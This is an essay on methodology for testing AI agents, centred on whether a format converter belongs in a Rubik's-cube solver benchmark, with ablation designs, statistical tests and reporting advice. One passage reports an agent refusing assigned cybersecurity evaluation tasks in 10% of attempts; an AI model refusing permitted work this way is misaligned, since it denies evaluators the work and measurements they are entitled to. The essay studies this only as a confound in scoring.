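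Testers who want to predict how an agent will perform in use should give it a converter only if it will have one in use. *Solving a Giant Rubik's Cube with a Quadruped Robot* (Amiet, Sánchez-Blanco Repgen et al., 2026) describes a four-legged robot that solves a 40-centimetre cube with its feet. The engineers wrote software that reads the colours from camera images, assembles them into a complete description of the cube for Kociemba's solver, and turns each move of the solution into flips, layer turns and walks around the cube. A test of this robot should include that software, because the robot never works without it.

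A safety assessment has to allow for help that the testers haven't given. METR (2024), which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, recommends measuring what a model could do after a moderate amount of further work, because someone might steal the model and fine-tune it, and the users of a popular model will try many more approaches than a test team can. If a model fails at a dangerous task only because it writes a file in the wrong format, a malicious person can fix that with a short script. A score without the converter would then understate the danger.

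### Reasons to leave conversion in

Many people want agents because the programs they use don't work together. For example, one program exports a table that another can't import, and nobody has written the code to connect them. If testers remove every such mismatch, the scores will overstate how well agents do this work.

When the same two formats must be connected repeatedly, though, someone can write a converter once and solve the problem, as happened with the robot. An agent that can program may write the converter itself and keep it. In practice, therefore, the important ability is handling formats the agent hasn't had to connect before. CubeBench has only one pair of formats, one of which is a widely used standard. To measure this ability in general, testers would need many pairs, including some invented for the test so that no model could have seen them in training.

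Another argument against supplying a converter is that some conversions require the ability being tested. CubeBench, for example, tests spatial reasoning, and a converter that turns the back face of its cube the right way up removes some of that reasoning from the test.

An agent can find the orientation without imagining how the flat drawing folds into a cube, so measuring spatial reasoning is not a good reason to withhold the converter. GPT-5 found the orientation by trial and error, and the software by Amiet and colleagues, which has to choose among four possible orientations for each face, matches the directions of shared edges. Testers who want to measure spatial reasoning could instead ask which sticker on the back face touches a given sticker on the up face, and require an answer without code. They could then supply the converter for the rest of the test.

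The argument for leaving the work to the agent is much stronger when the solver needs a written model. For example, the puzzle about three people and three chairs doesn't state the rule that people can't share a chair. A tool that added this rule would be doing part of the modelling, so calling it a converter would be misleading.

### Reasons to take it out

Notations involve arbitrary choices, such as the order of the faces in a cube string. An agent can learn the order from documentation, remember it from training or find it by trial and error, but it can't deduce it from an understanding of cubes. If the documentation omits this detail, a model's score may depend on whether it saw the solver's manual during training, but readers of the results would see only that some models had failed at a spatial task.

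GPT-5 solved 38 of the 40 string tasks without the converter, so the information available was evidently enough for one model. Working with incomplete documentation is a useful skill, and CubeBench can fairly be defended as a measure of how well agents learn to use unfamiliar tools. That defence doesn't justify presenting the same score as a measure of spatial reasoning. It is also hard to know how much of GPT-5's success came from working out the format and how much from having seen this common format in training.

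Instead of a converter, testers can give the agent a complete description of the solver's format, including an example of a scrambled cube next to its correct string. This is probably the best choice for a test of tool use, because the agent still has to do the conversion but can't fail for lack of a fact it had no way to deduce.

### Failures that come from the setup

METR sorts the failures that remain after some basic work on the agent into three categories, each with its own remedy. The examples here apply these categories to a test with a solver.

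| Category | Meaning | Example | What the testers do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | Easy to fix, unrelated to the model's underlying capability, and the same fix works on nearly all tasks | The prompt gives the wrong syntax for calling the solver | Fix it and rerun, patch the run, or count it as a success |
| Real | No obvious fix | The agent has clear instructions but keeps losing track of which sticker is which | Try to fix it on practice tasks, then let the remaining failures stand |
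| Tradeoff | Easy to fix for one kind of task, but the fix may not suit others | The agent needs a converter for this particular solver | Either of the above |

METR counts ignorance of how the tools work as a spurious failure, but it counts a lack of facts that matter only for particular tasks as a real one. The order of the faces in a solver's string is a fact about a tool, and it matters only for cube tasks, so not knowing it could be either kind of failure.

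The converter fits METR's tradeoff category well. This category covers simple additions to the tools that would help with one task but that nobody could feasibly build for every task. Testers may make such an addition at test time, as they would fix a spurious failure, or they can work on the problem using practice tasks and accept whatever failures remain in the real test. Adding the converter is the more cautious choice when the aim is to find the most a model can do.

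METR also lists warning signs that testers may not have got the best out of a model. One is a low success rate on easy tasks, because success rates should normally fall as tasks get harder. An assessor who followed METR's advice would have to investigate why Claude Sonnet 4, without the converter, did much worse on CubeBench's short string tasks than on the long ones.

These categories are useful for sorting failures, but they rest on little evidence. METR hadn't yet run a full evaluation this way when it published the guidelines, and it calls them "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". METR's *Autonomy evals guide* also warns that testers will overestimate a model if they treat real failures as spurious.

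Rerunning a failed case with a converter is safer than counting it as a success, because the agent might have failed at a later step anyway, or it might have had nothing correct to convert, as in CubeBench's failed corner-view run.

In *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute studied 6,390 attempts at 71 cybersecurity tasks by agents based on nine models, and found several causes of failure that a pass rate doesn't show. One agent refused to do the task in 10% of its attempts. Another set off the model provider's filter for policy violations in 30%. The testers had told the agents to call a tool on every turn, but two agents did so less than half the time. These aren't conversion failures, but each can lower a score for reasons that have little to do with cybersecurity skill.

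After a joint testing exercise, AISI recommends making its tasks and tools realistic, partly because this reduces tool errors. In a test meant to predict performance in use, realism can count for or against supplying a converter. A solver with an awkward input format is realistic if the agent's future users will have that solver and no converter.

### What school tests can teach

Education researchers have long argued about when a student should get help with a test. In the glossary of the US National Council on Measurement in Education, a change in testing conditions is an accommodation if the score keeps its meaning and a modification if the meaning changes.

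Whether help is appropriate depends on what the test is meant to measure. An official of the board that oversees the main US national school assessment favoured reading mathematics questions aloud to students who needed it, but told Education Week (2014) that doing the same with the reading test would turn it into a listening test. Similarly, a converter suits a test of planning but not a test of whether an agent can use an unfamiliar notation.

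Researchers have tried to settle such cases by testing students with and without the aid. Under the interaction hypothesis, a justified aid raises the scores of students who need it and leaves the others' scores unchanged. Sireci, Li and Scarpati, in *The Effects of Test Accommodation on Test Performance*, describe one experiment that matched this prediction. In it, 422 eighth-grade students, 183 of whom were still learning English, took a science test, and some received a dictionary that contained only words from the test. The dictionary helped the English learners and made no significant difference to the others, which suggests that it removed a language barrier without giving away any science.

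In most of the relevant studies in the review, every group gained from the help, and the students it was meant for usually gained more. Sireci and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker version of the hypothesis, which requires only that the intended group gain significantly more than the others. If everyone gains, the standard conditions may be too strict for everyone. For example, if extra time helps all students on a test that isn't supposed to measure speed, the time limit is probably too short. Likewise, if a converter helps every agent, the solver's documentation may be poor.

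CubeBench's string results fit the hypothesis, but they are weak evidence for it. The converter helped Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 far more than GPT-5, but GPT-5 had only two cubes left to gain. Any aid that lifts every agent to a perfect score will help the weakest agent most, so a tool that simply solved the cube would have produced the same gains.

Comparing scores is therefore not enough to justify a converter. The National Research Council's *Keeping Score for All* (2004) makes the same point about schools, where most research compares scores with and without an aid. It concludes that these comparisons show an aid's effect but don't directly address whether the resulting scores are valid. The council also requires the aid to be independent of the ability under test. Scores alone can't establish this, so testers have to argue it from what the converter does. Renaming colours and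 moving blocks of letters is independent of planning, but counting the bridges an island still needs, as one of TopoBench's tools did, is not independent of solving the puzzle.

A smaller gap between two groups can also be misleading. In one mathematics experiment reviewed by Sireci and colleagues, simpler English narrowed the gap between English learners and other students, but mainly because the other students did worse with the simpler version. Testers who add a converter should check how each agent's own score changes before concluding that it made the comparison fairer.

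The analogy with schools is imperfect, partly because schools usually know before a test which students have a disability or are learning English. Language models aren't diagnosed beforehand, and often the only sign that a model converts badly is that it scores higher with a converter. Using that gain as proof that the model needed the help would be circular. A separate test of conversion alone could show whether the model converts badly.

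Fairness is also simpler with models. Much of the dispute in education is about giving help to some students and not others. Testers can run every agent both with and without the converter, and an agent that starts afresh each time won't remember the first run. Researchers who want to compare students with and without help have to write a second version of the test or recruit a second group, because students remember the first test.

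Finally, a converter that is well justified now may make no difference in a year. A little extra training could remove the model's weakness in formatting, and the next version of the model may not have it.

### Three checks

Testers who are unsure whether a conversion belongs in their test can first check whether an equivalent notation changes the score. For example, they could alter CubeBench's solver to accept the faces in a different order, describe the new order just as clearly and run the same cubes again. The problem would be the same, so a large change in the score would have to come from the notation. A stable score would prove less, because an agent that is bad at all conversions would do equally badly with both orders.

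The next check is whether a person could do the conversion mechanically with the manual. A patient person could copy out the 54 letters from a drawing with numbered stickers without understanding how a cube turns. METR applies a similar standard to bad habits it considers spurious, which an attentive person without special expertise should be able to notice and correct. Turning a photograph of a chessboard into a full FEN string fails this check because, even with a manual, a person can't determine from the photograph whose turn it is. Writing the chairs puzzle for Z3 also fails.

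A researcher can still want to measure a mechanical step. Counting the squares in one of SokoBench's corridors is easy for people, but GPT-5 Mini had difficulty with it, which was one of the more interesting results of that test. If the model had been given a program to count the squares, the test would not have shown this difficulty.

The last check is whether a deployed system would include the converter. A chess program that keeps the FEN string of every position would pass it straight to an engine. An agent that has to try out a solver published last week would probably have no converter. This check matters most when the test is meant to predict performance in use. A researcher who wants to diagnose planning can supply a converter even if no deployed system would include one.

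For a test of planning with CubeBench's string, the second check favours supplying the converter, and so does the third if the product uses only one solver. For the chairs puzzle, the agent should do the modelling. The decision is harder for pictures of a cube, because the agent has to both read the colours and compose the string, which are separate skills. In such cases testers should run the test with and without the converter and report both scores.

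### When too little is left to test

The perfect scores on CubeBench's string tasks with the converter can't show which of the three models is best. Even a model that failed 7% of the time would have about a 5% chance of solving 40 cubes in a row.

The experiment by Jian and colleagues shows that the amount of help can move every model's score to the bottom or the top of the scale. In the first setting, the models had to write down all 54 colours after seeing the whole image. In the second, they could also crop the image, choosing where to look. In the third, a program cropped one sticker at a time, asked the model for the sticker's colour and recorded the answer in the right place. The program could also infer some stickers from patterns it had learned from earlier cubes. Each cell gives the percentage of stickers that were correct, then the percentage of cubes for which the result led to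 a solution.

| Model | Whole picture | Model chooses what to crop | Program crops each sticker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 26 / 0 | 99 / 96 | 100 / 100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 / 0 | 91 / 71 | 100 / 100 |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 16 / 0 | 17 / 0 | 100 / 100 |

The models differ in how many cubes they solve only in the second setting, since they do equally badly in the first and equally well in the third. Random guessing among six colours would get about 17% of the stickers right, so Qwen did no better than chance until the program took over. In the third setting, the model had little to do except name the colour of a single square.

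Even with numbered stickers, the test may not have separated seeing the colours from writing them down in order. GPT-5.4 failed on 4% of the cubes in the second setting and got 1.17% of all stickers wrong. If every error was on a failed cube, the failed cubes averaged about 16 wrong stickers each. The same calculation gives about 16 for Gemini. A model that misread an occasional colour would get only one or two stickers wrong, so these models more likely lost their place in the sequence or misread whole faces.

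A model that programs well enough may not need the supplied solver. Sakana AI asked five systems to write a Rubik's Cube solver in Python without any ready-made package for cubes. Two were its own Fugu and Fugu-Ultra, which pass requests on to models from other companies, and the other three were leading models that it doesn't name. Each system had one attempt. The program received a cube as a string of stickers and had to return a list of moves.

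| System | Cubes solved | Average solution | Average time per cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fugu-Ultra | 300 of 300 | 19.72 moves | 72.6 seconds |
| Model A | 300 of 300 | 19.76 moves | 67.2 seconds |
| Fugu | 300 of 300 | 21.15 moves | 1.9 seconds |
| Model B | 0 of 300 | – | – |
| Model C | 0 of 300 | – | – |

The programs by Models B and C crashed before solving a single cube. Sakana AI treats the contrast as decisive evidence of how reliably its systems write code, but each system wrote only one program, which was then tested on 300 cubes. METR classes writing a large block of code without testing it as a tradeoff failure, which some changes to the agent might fix. If Models B and C had been able to run their code and read the error messages, they might well have repaired it. Their scores of zero are therefore weak evidence that they can't write a working solver.

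In tests like CubeBench, a model that writes its own solver, as in the three successes, can design it to read the test's string directly, so it needs neither the supplied solver nor a converter. CubeBench's Basic agents solved no long tasks in 2025. If a newer model could write such a solver during the test, it would solve the long string tasks on its own. Comparing it with an agent that receives a solver would then no longer show how well the model plans without one.

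Solution length and running time can still separate systems that solve every cube. Fugu's solutions were more than one move longer than Fugu-Ultra's, but its program was nearly 40 times as fast. This comparison works only because the systems wrote their own solvers. When testers supply the solver, solution length mostly reflects the solver's quality.

Agents in use will normally be able to program. To measure performance in use, it therefore makes more sense to allow self-written solvers and record which agents rely on them than to forbid code, as Jian and colleagues did for reading images. Good methods for solving a Rubik's Cube have been public for decades, so a model may largely be reproducing an algorithm it has seen. A puzzle invented for the test would give better evidence of whether the model can devise an algorithm itself.

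## Measuring how much failure comes from conversion

Testers can measure how many of an agent's failures come from conversion by running the same cases several times and changing one form of help at a time. Gao and colleagues did part of this in CubeBench, running the same cubes with no solver, with a solver, and with a solver and converter. A few more conditions would separate causes of failure that these three do not distinguish.

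### The conditions

| Condition | What the agent gets |
|---|---|
| No solver | The problem and the ordinary tools |
| Bare solver | A solver, with only the instructions needed to call it |
| Documented solver | A solver, a full description of its input format, and a scrambled cube next to its correct string |
| Solver with converter | A solver that accepts the observation format |
| True state supplied | A solver that receives the correct state directly from the test, so the agent only has to call it |
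| Converter without solver | The problem in the solver's notation, but no solver |
| Conversion alone | The problem in the observation format, with instructions to write the solver's string and stop |

CubeBench's Standard-Solver agent probably falls between the bare-solver and documented-solver conditions. Before its first call to the solver, GPT-5 already planned to put the faces in the solver's order and read the answer as counts of quarter turns. It probably got both conventions from the tool's description, but it still had the back face upside down.

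Before running any model, testers should run a plain script that takes the true state, converts it, calls the solver and makes the moves. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) recommends an automatic solution like this to show that the tasks work. If the script fails on any cube, the test is at fault.

Testers who improve the documentation by watching agents fail on the test cubes will overfit it to those cubes. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of ten governments' AI evaluation bodies, calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in trying to get the best performance from a model. It recommends using separate cases for tuning and for the final result. Tests of agents are formally outside its scope, but it notes that many of its practices apply to them.

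The guidance also warns that a company may change how it serves a model without any sign in the scores. Testers should therefore alternate between conditions instead of finishing one before starting the next.

### What each difference estimates

| Subtract | From | To estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Bare solver | Documented solver | Failures from not knowing the format |
| Documented solver | Solver with converter | Failures to convert despite knowing the format |
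| Solver with converter | True state supplied | Failures to perceive the state and write it down |
| True state supplied | 100% | Failures to call the solver or carry out its answer |
| No solver | Converter without solver | Help or harm from the solver's notation itself |
| Converter without solver | Solver with converter | What the solver adds when the agent doesn't have to convert |

The first two differences add up to the conversion gap. Separating them matters because better instructions can teach an agent the format but may do little for one that keeps losing its place in a 54-letter string.

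Supplying the true state is mainly useful when the agent is shown pictures. An agent that already sees the cube as a complete string has little left to perceive, so supplying the true state should give almost the same result as the converter.

Giving the agent the converter without a solver shows how much the converter alone affects the scores. In TopoBench, rewriting a puzzle as integers changed the scores a great deal, although no solver was available. A converter that shows the agent its output could have a similar effect, and testers who didn't test the converter alone would wrongly credit that effect to the solver. This condition would add little in CubeBench, where the converter works inside the solver tool and returns only the solution.

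When measuring conversion alone, testers should count a string as correct only if every letter matches. GPT-5's first string in the logged run had 50 of its 54 letters right, or 93%, but the solver could not use it. A per-letter score would make such an agent look nearly perfect, even if it turned the back face the wrong way every time. The first attempt is worth scoring separately from later ones, because the first shows whether the agent can convert and the later ones show whether it can use an error message. Exact matching doesn't suit solvers that need a written model.

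Testers on a small budget should keep the conditions with the bare solver, the solver with converter, and conversion alone. Conversion alone needs one short answer per case instead of a full run, so they can test hundreds of cases. If the agent sees pictures, they should add the true-state condition next. They also need the no-solver condition if they want to make any claim about planning, or if the problems are easy enough for the agent to solve unaided. The first condition they can drop is the one with the converter but no solver.

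### A chain of probabilities

A simple model reduces the agent's five links to four factors:

pass rate = P(perceive) × P(convert) × P(solve) × P(execute)

Each factor is the probability that a step succeeds, given that the earlier steps succeeded. "Solve" means getting an answer from the solver, and "execute" includes translating that answer into moves.

With a converter, P(convert) becomes 1. If the other factors stay the same, P(convert) without the converter equals the pass rate without it divided by the pass rate with it. This table applies the model to CubeBench's string tasks, with short and long tasks combined.

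| Model | Solved without converter | Solved with converter | Implied P(convert) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 0.95 | 0.83 to 0.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 0.675 | 0.52 to 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 0.60 | 0.45 to 0.74 |

The ratio and the conversion gap give the same information for string input, because every agent with the converter solved every cube, but they differ for pictures. From the unfolded image, GPT-5 solved 27 cubes without the converter and 35 with it. The gap is 0.20, so GPT-5 failed a fifth of all cases because of conversion. The ratio is 27/35, or 0.77, so it converted successfully in about three quarters of the cases it could otherwise have passed.

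Testers can also calculate the share of failures that the converter removes. For GPT-5 on the unfolded image, failures fell from 13 to 5, so the converter removed 8 of 13, or 62%. On the string, it removed every failure for all three models.

### Where the model strains

On the face view, GPT-5 solved 39 cubes without the converter and 37 with it. This implies a P(convert) of 39/37, or 1.05, but a probability can't exceed 1. Chance could explain this, but the calculation also relies on the assumption that the converter changes nothing except conversion. That assumption is false for pictures, because the two tools require different strings. The 0.77 for the unfolded image looks reasonable but relies on the same false assumption.

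Even with string input, retries obscure how often the agent converts correctly on its first attempt. The solver rejects most bad strings and the agent can try again, so P(convert) is the chance of eventually getting the string right. If an agent had three tries, each with the same independent chance of success, it would need only a 63% chance per try to succeed 95% of the time. GPT-5's P(convert) of 0.95 is therefore compatible with a much lower first-attempt rate, which only a test of conversion alone can measure.

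An agent may also pass without converting anything. GPT-5 solved 15 of 20 short string tasks without a solver. Suppose it searched for the answer itself whenever conversion failed, and that search worked 75% of the time. Converting correctly in 80% of cases would then produce its score of 19 out of 20 with the solver (0.80 + 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.95). Long tasks give a cleaner estimate of conversion failure because no model could solve them without a solver.

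Claude Sonnet 4's results don't fit the model either. Its implied P(convert) is 0.35 on short tasks and 0.85 on long ones, although conversion is equally hard on both. If the agent gave up on the solver in some short tasks, the division would count those tasks as failures to convert. The combined figure of 0.60 averages two quite different results and shouldn't be used to predict either.

### The solver's gain is net of conversion losses

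The gain from a solver is the pass rate with it minus the pass rate without it. When the agent has no converter, that gain is:

P(convert) × pass rate with converter − pass rate without solver

On short string tasks, bad conversion lowers the gain enough to change the order of the models.

| Model | No solver | Gain from solver alone | Gain from solver with converter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
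| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.95 |

Gemini appears to benefit twice as much as Claude without the converter, but Claude gains slightly more when the converter is used. GPT-5's gain is small for a different reason. It already solved most short tasks, so it could gain at most 0.25.

The formula also gives a break-even point. An agent that always relies on the solver benefits only if P(convert) is greater than its unaided pass rate divided by its pass rate with the converter. An agent that searched as well as GPT-5 but converted like Claude on short tasks would solve 7 cubes instead of 15 if it always relied on the solver.

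### How much 40 cases can show

The chain table uses Wilson intervals, a standard method for proportions. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that captures the true rate about 95% of the time. A simpler method, which assumes that errors follow a bell curve, works badly here. For 38 of 40, it gives 0.88 to 1.02, which includes impossible rates. For 40 of 40, it gives an interval of zero width, even though 40 successes don't prove that the agent never fails. The Wilson interval is 0.91 to 1.00. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that bell-curve error bars are usually much too small on tests with fewer than a few hundred cases.

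Testers can use Fisher's exact test to compare two pass rates when the two groups contain different cases. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if both groups had the same true pass rate. By convention, researchers treat a p-value below 0.05 as evidence of a real difference.

Claude's results, 7 of 20 on short tasks and 17 of 20 on long ones, come from different cubes, so Fisher's test applies and gives a p-value of 0.003. This comparison was picked out because it looked odd, and any of three models could have been checked, so the p-value should be multiplied by three. That gives 0.009, so the difference is probably real.

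When the same cubes appear in both conditions, McNemar's test makes better use of the data. It ignores cubes with the same result in both conditions and checks whether the rest are split evenly between those that improved and those that got worse. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) uses Wilson intervals for single results, McNemar's test for shared cases and Fisher's test across problems of different sizes. The Python library *evalci* (2026) provides Wilson intervals and McNemar's test, with an exact version for when fewer than 25 cases changed their result, as in all the CubeBench comparisons here.

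With the string format, every cube whose result changed went from failure to success when the agent got the converter. McNemar's p-value is 0.0002 for Gemini's 13 cubes and 0.00003 for Claude's 16. For GPT-5's two cubes it is 0.50, and Fisher's test gives nearly the same value, 0.49. GPT-5's increase from 38 to 40 successes could therefore be due to chance.

For the unfolded image, the published totals don't show whether GPT-5's 5 failures with the converter were among its 13 failures without it. The p-value is 0.008 if all of them were and 0.10 if none were. Fisher's test, which ignores the pairing, gives 0.06. Publishing the result for each cube would make it possible to calculate the correct p-value.

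The same caution applies to comparisons between models. Without the converter, Gemini solved three more string tasks than Claude, but the p-value for that difference is at least 0.25 however many tasks both models failed. GPT-5's lead over both is statistically significant regardless of the overlap in failures.

A high p-value doesn't show that conversion has no effect on how well GPT-5 performs. Newcombe's method for combining the two Wilson intervals gives an interval of −0.04 to 0.17 for GPT-5's conversion gap. *BudgetBench* (2026), a protocol for comparing how agents store memories, notes that an interval containing zero establishes neither equality nor equivalence.

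### How many cases to run

CubeBench was too small to detect a conversion problem of the size GPT-5 may have. An agent that never fails with the converter has to fail on at least six of 40 cubes without it before either test gives a p-value below 0.05. If the agent's true pass rate without the converter is 0.95, it would fail on six or more cubes only about 1% of the time.

Testers need about 157 cases per condition to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true success rate of 0.95 from 1.00. With 150 cases, the chance is 77%. Larger losses take fewer cases to detect, about 78 for a true rate of 0.90 and 39 for 0.80. Reusing the same cases across conditions doesn't reduce these numbers when the agent never fails in the converter condition, because paired and unpaired tests then both require six failures to reach significance. Reusing cases does help when some are hard for the agent in every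 condition.

*BudgetBench* gives similar rules of thumb: 30 to 50 cases per task for a rough comparison with one model, and at least 100 per task family for a benchmark that ranks alternatives. CubeBench's 20 cases per cell fall short of both.

Running 157 cases in two conditions would cost about $300 at CubeBench's average for GPT-5, which is just under a dollar per run. That average comes from unaided agents working in all four formats, so the actual cost could differ. Testers could use new random scrambles instead of searching for positions of a specific depth, because cubes are easy to generate and the conversion is the same at any depth. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends calculating a test's power, its chance of detecting a difference of a given size, before running it.

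Repeating the same case is also useful, because an agent may pass it once and fail it the next time. Gao and colleagues ran three trials per cube when they broke down the unaided agents' results by depth, but the solver results look like single runs, since they are all multiples of 0.05. Three runs on one cube give less information than three runs on different cubes if some cubes suit the agent better than others. Testers who have repeated runs and many cases can use a mixed model, which estimates the effect of a condition while allowing each case its own difficulty. NIST, the US standards agency, applied mixed models to results from 22 language models and found that this method often quantifies uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

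### What to log

The difference between conditions shows how many failures the converter removes, and testers can use the logs to see how the agent failed. For every solver call, the test should save the string the agent submitted, the solver's reply, and the correct string for the cube at that moment. Testers who have built a converter can use it to produce the correct string automatically.

| Count | How to find it |
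|---|---|
| Solver calls | Count them in each run, including runs with none |
| Rejected inputs | The solver returned an error |
| Accepted wrong inputs | The solver returned an answer, but the submitted string differs from the correct one |
| Correct plans wrongly executed | The string was correct and the solver's moves would have solved the cube, but the agent left it unsolved |

A text search can find the inputs that the solver rejected. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends programmatic checks of this kind for standard errors. To find wrong inputs that the solver accepted, testers need the saved correct string for comparison.

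Dubois and colleagues also suggest reading runs in which a model solves hard tasks but fails easy ones. Claude's 13 failed short tasks would be a good place to start. Few solver calls would support the guess that Claude gave up on the solver, while many rejected strings would suggest that conversion caused the failures.

When the agent sees pictures, a wrong solver string can come from misread colours or from bad conversion. If the agent first writes down the colours in the observation format, testers can compare that record with the true state. If it writes the solver string directly, testers may not be able to tell the two errors apart from the log, and they need the condition with the true state.

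How often an error occurs doesn't show how much harm it does. When Maniparambil and colleagues inserted mistakes into partly solved puzzles, breaking a rule of the puzzle lowered accuracy by about 11 percentage points, although that mistake appeared in only 2 to 7% of the reasoning they examined. Going over the same reasoning again was among the most common patterns and had no measurable effect. Likewise, an agent may have many strings rejected and still pass, so testers should count rejections in successful runs too.

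Testers could adapt this method to conversion by giving the agent the correct string right after its first rejection. If the agent then solved the cube, the conversion error was the only problem, but if it still failed, it had another problem as well.

In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) advise against claiming causes from logs without an experiment that changes the suspected cause. They cite analyses that attributed more than half of failed tasks to tool errors. Such errors are therefore worth looking for, but an agent that made one might have failed anyway.

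In their case study, Kirgis and colleagues found errors or ambiguities in 25 of 50 tasks in a test of airline customer service. When they excluded these tasks, the average share of tasks that agents passed five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. These figures imply that agents passed only about 1.6% of the excluded tasks all five times. Faulty tasks would produce such a low rate, but so would very hard ones, and removing either kind would raise the average. Kirgis and colleagues checked the excluded tasks by hand, which makes faults the likelier explanation, but only repairing and rerunning the tasks would show what the agents could do. For the same reason, testers who find conversion failures should rerun those cases with a converter instead of deleting them.

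### What to disclose

Zhu and colleagues assessed ten widely used agent benchmarks, and none met all of their reporting criteria, which include statistical significance, guidance on interpreting the results, and suitable baselines. NAAIMES asks testers to keep full logs and to record the model version, the provider, the test code version and all relevant settings.

A report on a test with a solver should also include:

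- the exact description of the input format that the agent received, with any example
- the solver's error messages and the limits on retries, steps and time
- whether the agent could write and run code
- everything the converter does, especially if it fills in missing information or checks whether a state is legal
- the number of passes and cases in each condition, with intervals
- the result of each case in each condition, so that others can run paired tests
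- the number of rejected inputs, accepted wrong inputs and correct plans wrongly executed
- which conditions the testers didn't run, and which explanations for failure this leaves open

Testers should also choose their main comparison before they see any results, and they should publish that choice. NAAIMES describes this as good practice for AI evaluations in general. With seven conditions, several models and several observation formats, a few differences will look significant by chance, and readers can't correct for comparisons they don't know about.

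NIST invited comments until the end of March 2026 on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a first draft of voluntary practices. The draft noted that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge".
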